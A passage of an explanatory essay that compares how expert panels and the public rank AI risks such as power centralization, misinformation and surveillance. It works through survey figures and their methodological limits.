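The financial threshold is much easier to reach. A loss of $100 billion also counts as catastrophic, although it is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly economic output. One panellist argued that scams already cost Australia alone about $10 billion a year, and that the worldwide cost was far above the catastrophic level, which the panellist put at $20 billion a year. Someone reasoning this way could give false information a high chance of causing catastrophe without expecting any harm to democracy. Another panellist judged disinformation by the democracy column instead.

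The researchers admit that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. The catastrophic level is far broader than Bostrom's existential risk because it includes disasters humanity would recover from.

### The ratings

The severity score is the average level, with negligible harm counting as 1 and catastrophic harm as 5. For example, an expert might give 5 points to negligible harm, 12 to minor, 32 to substantial, 33 to severe and 18 to catastrophic. The score would be

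(5 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 32 × 3 + 33 × 4 + 18 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.47.

That score and the 18% chance of catastrophe are the panel's actual figures for power centralization, but the other four numbers are invented. The study reports both the score and the chance of catastrophe because the same score could come from an expert who saw no chance of catastrophe but was sure the harm would be either substantial or severe.

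Panellists rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

| Risk | Severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
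| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of consensus reality | No higher than 3.44 | More than 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Disinformation and influence | No higher than 3.44 | More than 5% | 5% to 10% |

The paper gives exact scores only for the five most severe risks and plots the others on charts. The ranges in the table come from its general findings that, with mitigations, every risk stayed above 5% and only five, including power centralization, stayed above 10%.

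The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the experts' answers to see how much the average changes. They show how much the result depends on who was on the panel, but not whether the panel is right. The intervals for power centralization and false information overlap considerably, so the gap between their estimated chances of catastrophe is uncertain. Their severity scores differ by only 0.03 points.

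With mitigations, the panel's severity scores were all between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower. Its estimated chance of a catastrophe fell from 18% to 11% for power centralization and from 17% to 7% for reckless competition between AI developers. The panel therefore expected ordinary measures to work less well against concentrated power than against reckless competition. One panellist argued that the organisations building AI are often best placed to profit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself and technical fixes can't easily reverse it. But the study didn't specify any mitigations, and panellists may have imagined very different ones.

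It matters little that power centralization stays just above 10% while false information falls below it. The researchers call 10% a descriptive reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

### Where surveillance went

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* groups surveillance with disinformation and influence in one of its 24 risks, "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". The definition covers disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, and automated censorship and propaganda. The paper's text shortens the name to "disinformation & influence", leaving out surveillance. A panellist who chose the item because of facial recognition therefore appears under the same label as one who chose it because of fake accounts.

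A separate item, loss of privacy, covers AI systems that leak personal information or infer it without consent, and doesn't mention governments. The study therefore can't show how many experts were worried about mass surveillance.

The two items closest to information collapse also differ from what the public fears. "False information" means errors that AI systems make by accident. "Loss of consensus reality" means personalised misinformation that shows people only what fits their existing beliefs. Neither definition covers the liar's dividend or people losing faith in genuine recordings.

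### The experts' greatest concerns

Panellists named their three greatest concerns, which could include risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks were named most often, by 26.8% of panellists, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6% each). If panellists had chosen at random, 12.5% would have named each risk.

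These shares represent about 73, 64, 60 and 59 people, so a few panellists could have changed the order. More than three-quarters of the panel left power centralization out of their top three. People with similar fears may also have split their votes between the two information risks. Between 22% and 44% of the panel chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both, so information risks could have been the panel's most common worry.

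Some panellists linked the risks. One imagined the three largest AI companies gathering enormous amounts of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. That scenario involves companies gaining power as well as a state watching people, so it doesn't fit neatly under any one of the 24 headings.

For most risks, the panel gave the main responsibility to companies that develop general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable. Assigning responsibility this way makes sense for a faulty medical system but is more awkward for surveillance and power concentration, where a company or government may be causing the harm. One panellist made a similar objection about false information, arguing that governments that stay in power through it have no incentive to prevent it.

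### Beliefs and frequencies

The researchers say their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster can base an 18% chance of rain on records of many similar days, but there are no records of worlds in which AI companies became extremely powerful. The researchers list power centralization among the risks on which panellists disagreed more because there was no such history to estimate from.

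They also warn that subject specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 have ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those forecasts can't be compared directly with the panel's, since at least one tournament counted only disasters that killed more than 800 million people, while the panel's threshold was 1 million.

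Nor can the risks simply be combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The researchers reject this kind of calculation because the panel never estimated a combined probability, and the risks are probably connected. A single coup might count as power centralization, disinformation and a failure of governance.

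### What AI researchers say unprompted

The Delphi panel chose from a list, but a much larger survey let experts answer in their own words. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team read and sorted 3,718 answers by hand, counting some under more than one heading.

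Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Privacy had 4.0%, power concentration 3.9%, existential risk 3.4% and manipulation 1.9%. The team had no category for surveillance, so any mentions of it are probably under privacy or malicious use. Karanam notes that few people who worried about misuse gave specific examples, so it is unclear how many were thinking of a police state.

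The survey's headline result is that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. This is fair, but respondents could give only their greatest worry. Someone who considers extinction a serious possibility could still name misinformation because it is already happening. The same caution applies to power concentration, which 3.9% of the researchers UCL surveyed mentioned and 23.5% of the Delphi panel put among their top three. Part of that difference comes from the panel having three choices and a list, as it did when surveys of the public named government surveillance. The Delphi panel also consisted of people who work on AI's risks, while UCL surveyed people who do AI research of any kind.

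### The same questions for experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 people who roughly matched the German population and 119 academics working on AI, 77 of them in Germany. Each participant saw 15 short statements, drawn from the same set of 71, about what AI will be doing in ten years, and rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how good or bad it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

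| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 71 | 55 | 62 | 46 |
| controls what messages we receive | 65 | 52 | 65 | 56 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |
| is influenced by an elite | 52 | 28 | 57 | 45 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

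On average across all the statements, experts saw much less risk than the public did. But they gave a higher risk rating than the public for four of the five harms in the table, and the gap was smaller than average for the fifth. About 25 experts rated each statement, so a gap of less than about 25 points on any one statement could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the same reversal in four related statements, especially since experts usually gave lower ratings than the public.

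Most surveys of the public measure how worried people are, but these answers also measure how likely people think each development is. The Germans rated an AI that supervises private life as the fourth most likely of the 71 developments, behind self-driving cars, misuse by criminals and AI that learns faster than people. Experts also thought it likely, but they gave "AI destroys humanity" a likelihood of −76, while the public gave it −20. Both groups therefore thought pervasive monitoring was far more likely than extinction. The statements don't specify who does the supervising or what happens to the people it catches, so they cover little more than the first two steps of the surveillance scenario.

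The public was much less hostile than experts to AI that supervises behaviour in public, rating it −22 overall compared with the experts' −51. The German public also rated AI that prevents crimes slightly positively, while experts rated it slightly negatively. Some members of the public may associate street cameras with safety. The public disliked supervision of people's private lives far more, rating it −51.

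One weakness is that respondents rated the risk to themselves personally. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society but left it out of their analysis because the answers closely matched those about personal risk. They describe the ratings as quick emotional reactions to short statements, and they say they found most of the experts through academic networks or from addresses in publications.

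### The rankings side by side

The table below combines these surveys with two earlier American ones. The public's answers in their own words come from the 330 people Moreira and colleagues surveyed, and their ratings of a list come from the 403 people in the Clearer Thinking survey. The expert columns for those questions use the UCL survey and the Delphi panel's top concerns.

| Danger | How researchers asked | Experts' rank | Public's rank |
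|---|---|---|---|
| AI supervising private life | Risk of 71 statements | 6th | 2nd |
| AI supervising behaviour in public | Risk of 71 statements | 8th | 23rd |
| AI controlling the messages people receive | Risk of 71 statements | 5th | 9th |
| AI dividing society | Risk of 71 statements | 10th | 20th |
| An elite influencing AI | Risk of 71 statements | 11th | 24th |
| Misinformation | Own words | 3rd | 3rd |
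| Loss of jobs | Own words | 4th | 1st |
| Loss of privacy | Own words | Joint 9th | Below the top four |
| Misinformation or disinformation | List | 3rd of 24 | Top three of 16 |
| Concentrated power | List | 2nd of 24 | 5th of 16 |
| Authoritarian control | List | No separate item | Top three of 16 |

Only the rows on the 71 statements use the same questions for both groups. In those rows, the public ranked the supervision of private life above almost everything else, while experts ranked the other four dangers higher than the public did. The comparison covers one country's public and a small group of experts, and each group's ranks depend on which other statements were on the list.

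The rows for answers in people's own words are roughly comparable, though the respondents lived in different countries and different teams grouped the answers. Both surveys asked an open question about fears, and in both a broad category of misuse ranked above misinformation. The clearest difference is that jobs ranked first for the American public and fourth for AI researchers.

The rows that use lists are not comparable, because the Delphi panel could choose only three risks while the Americans rated all sixteen, and because the lists divided the dangers differently. The Delphi list had no item for authoritarian control, so an expert who feared a dictatorship had to choose between power centralization and the item that included surveillance. This may be part of the reason experts ranked power centralization higher.
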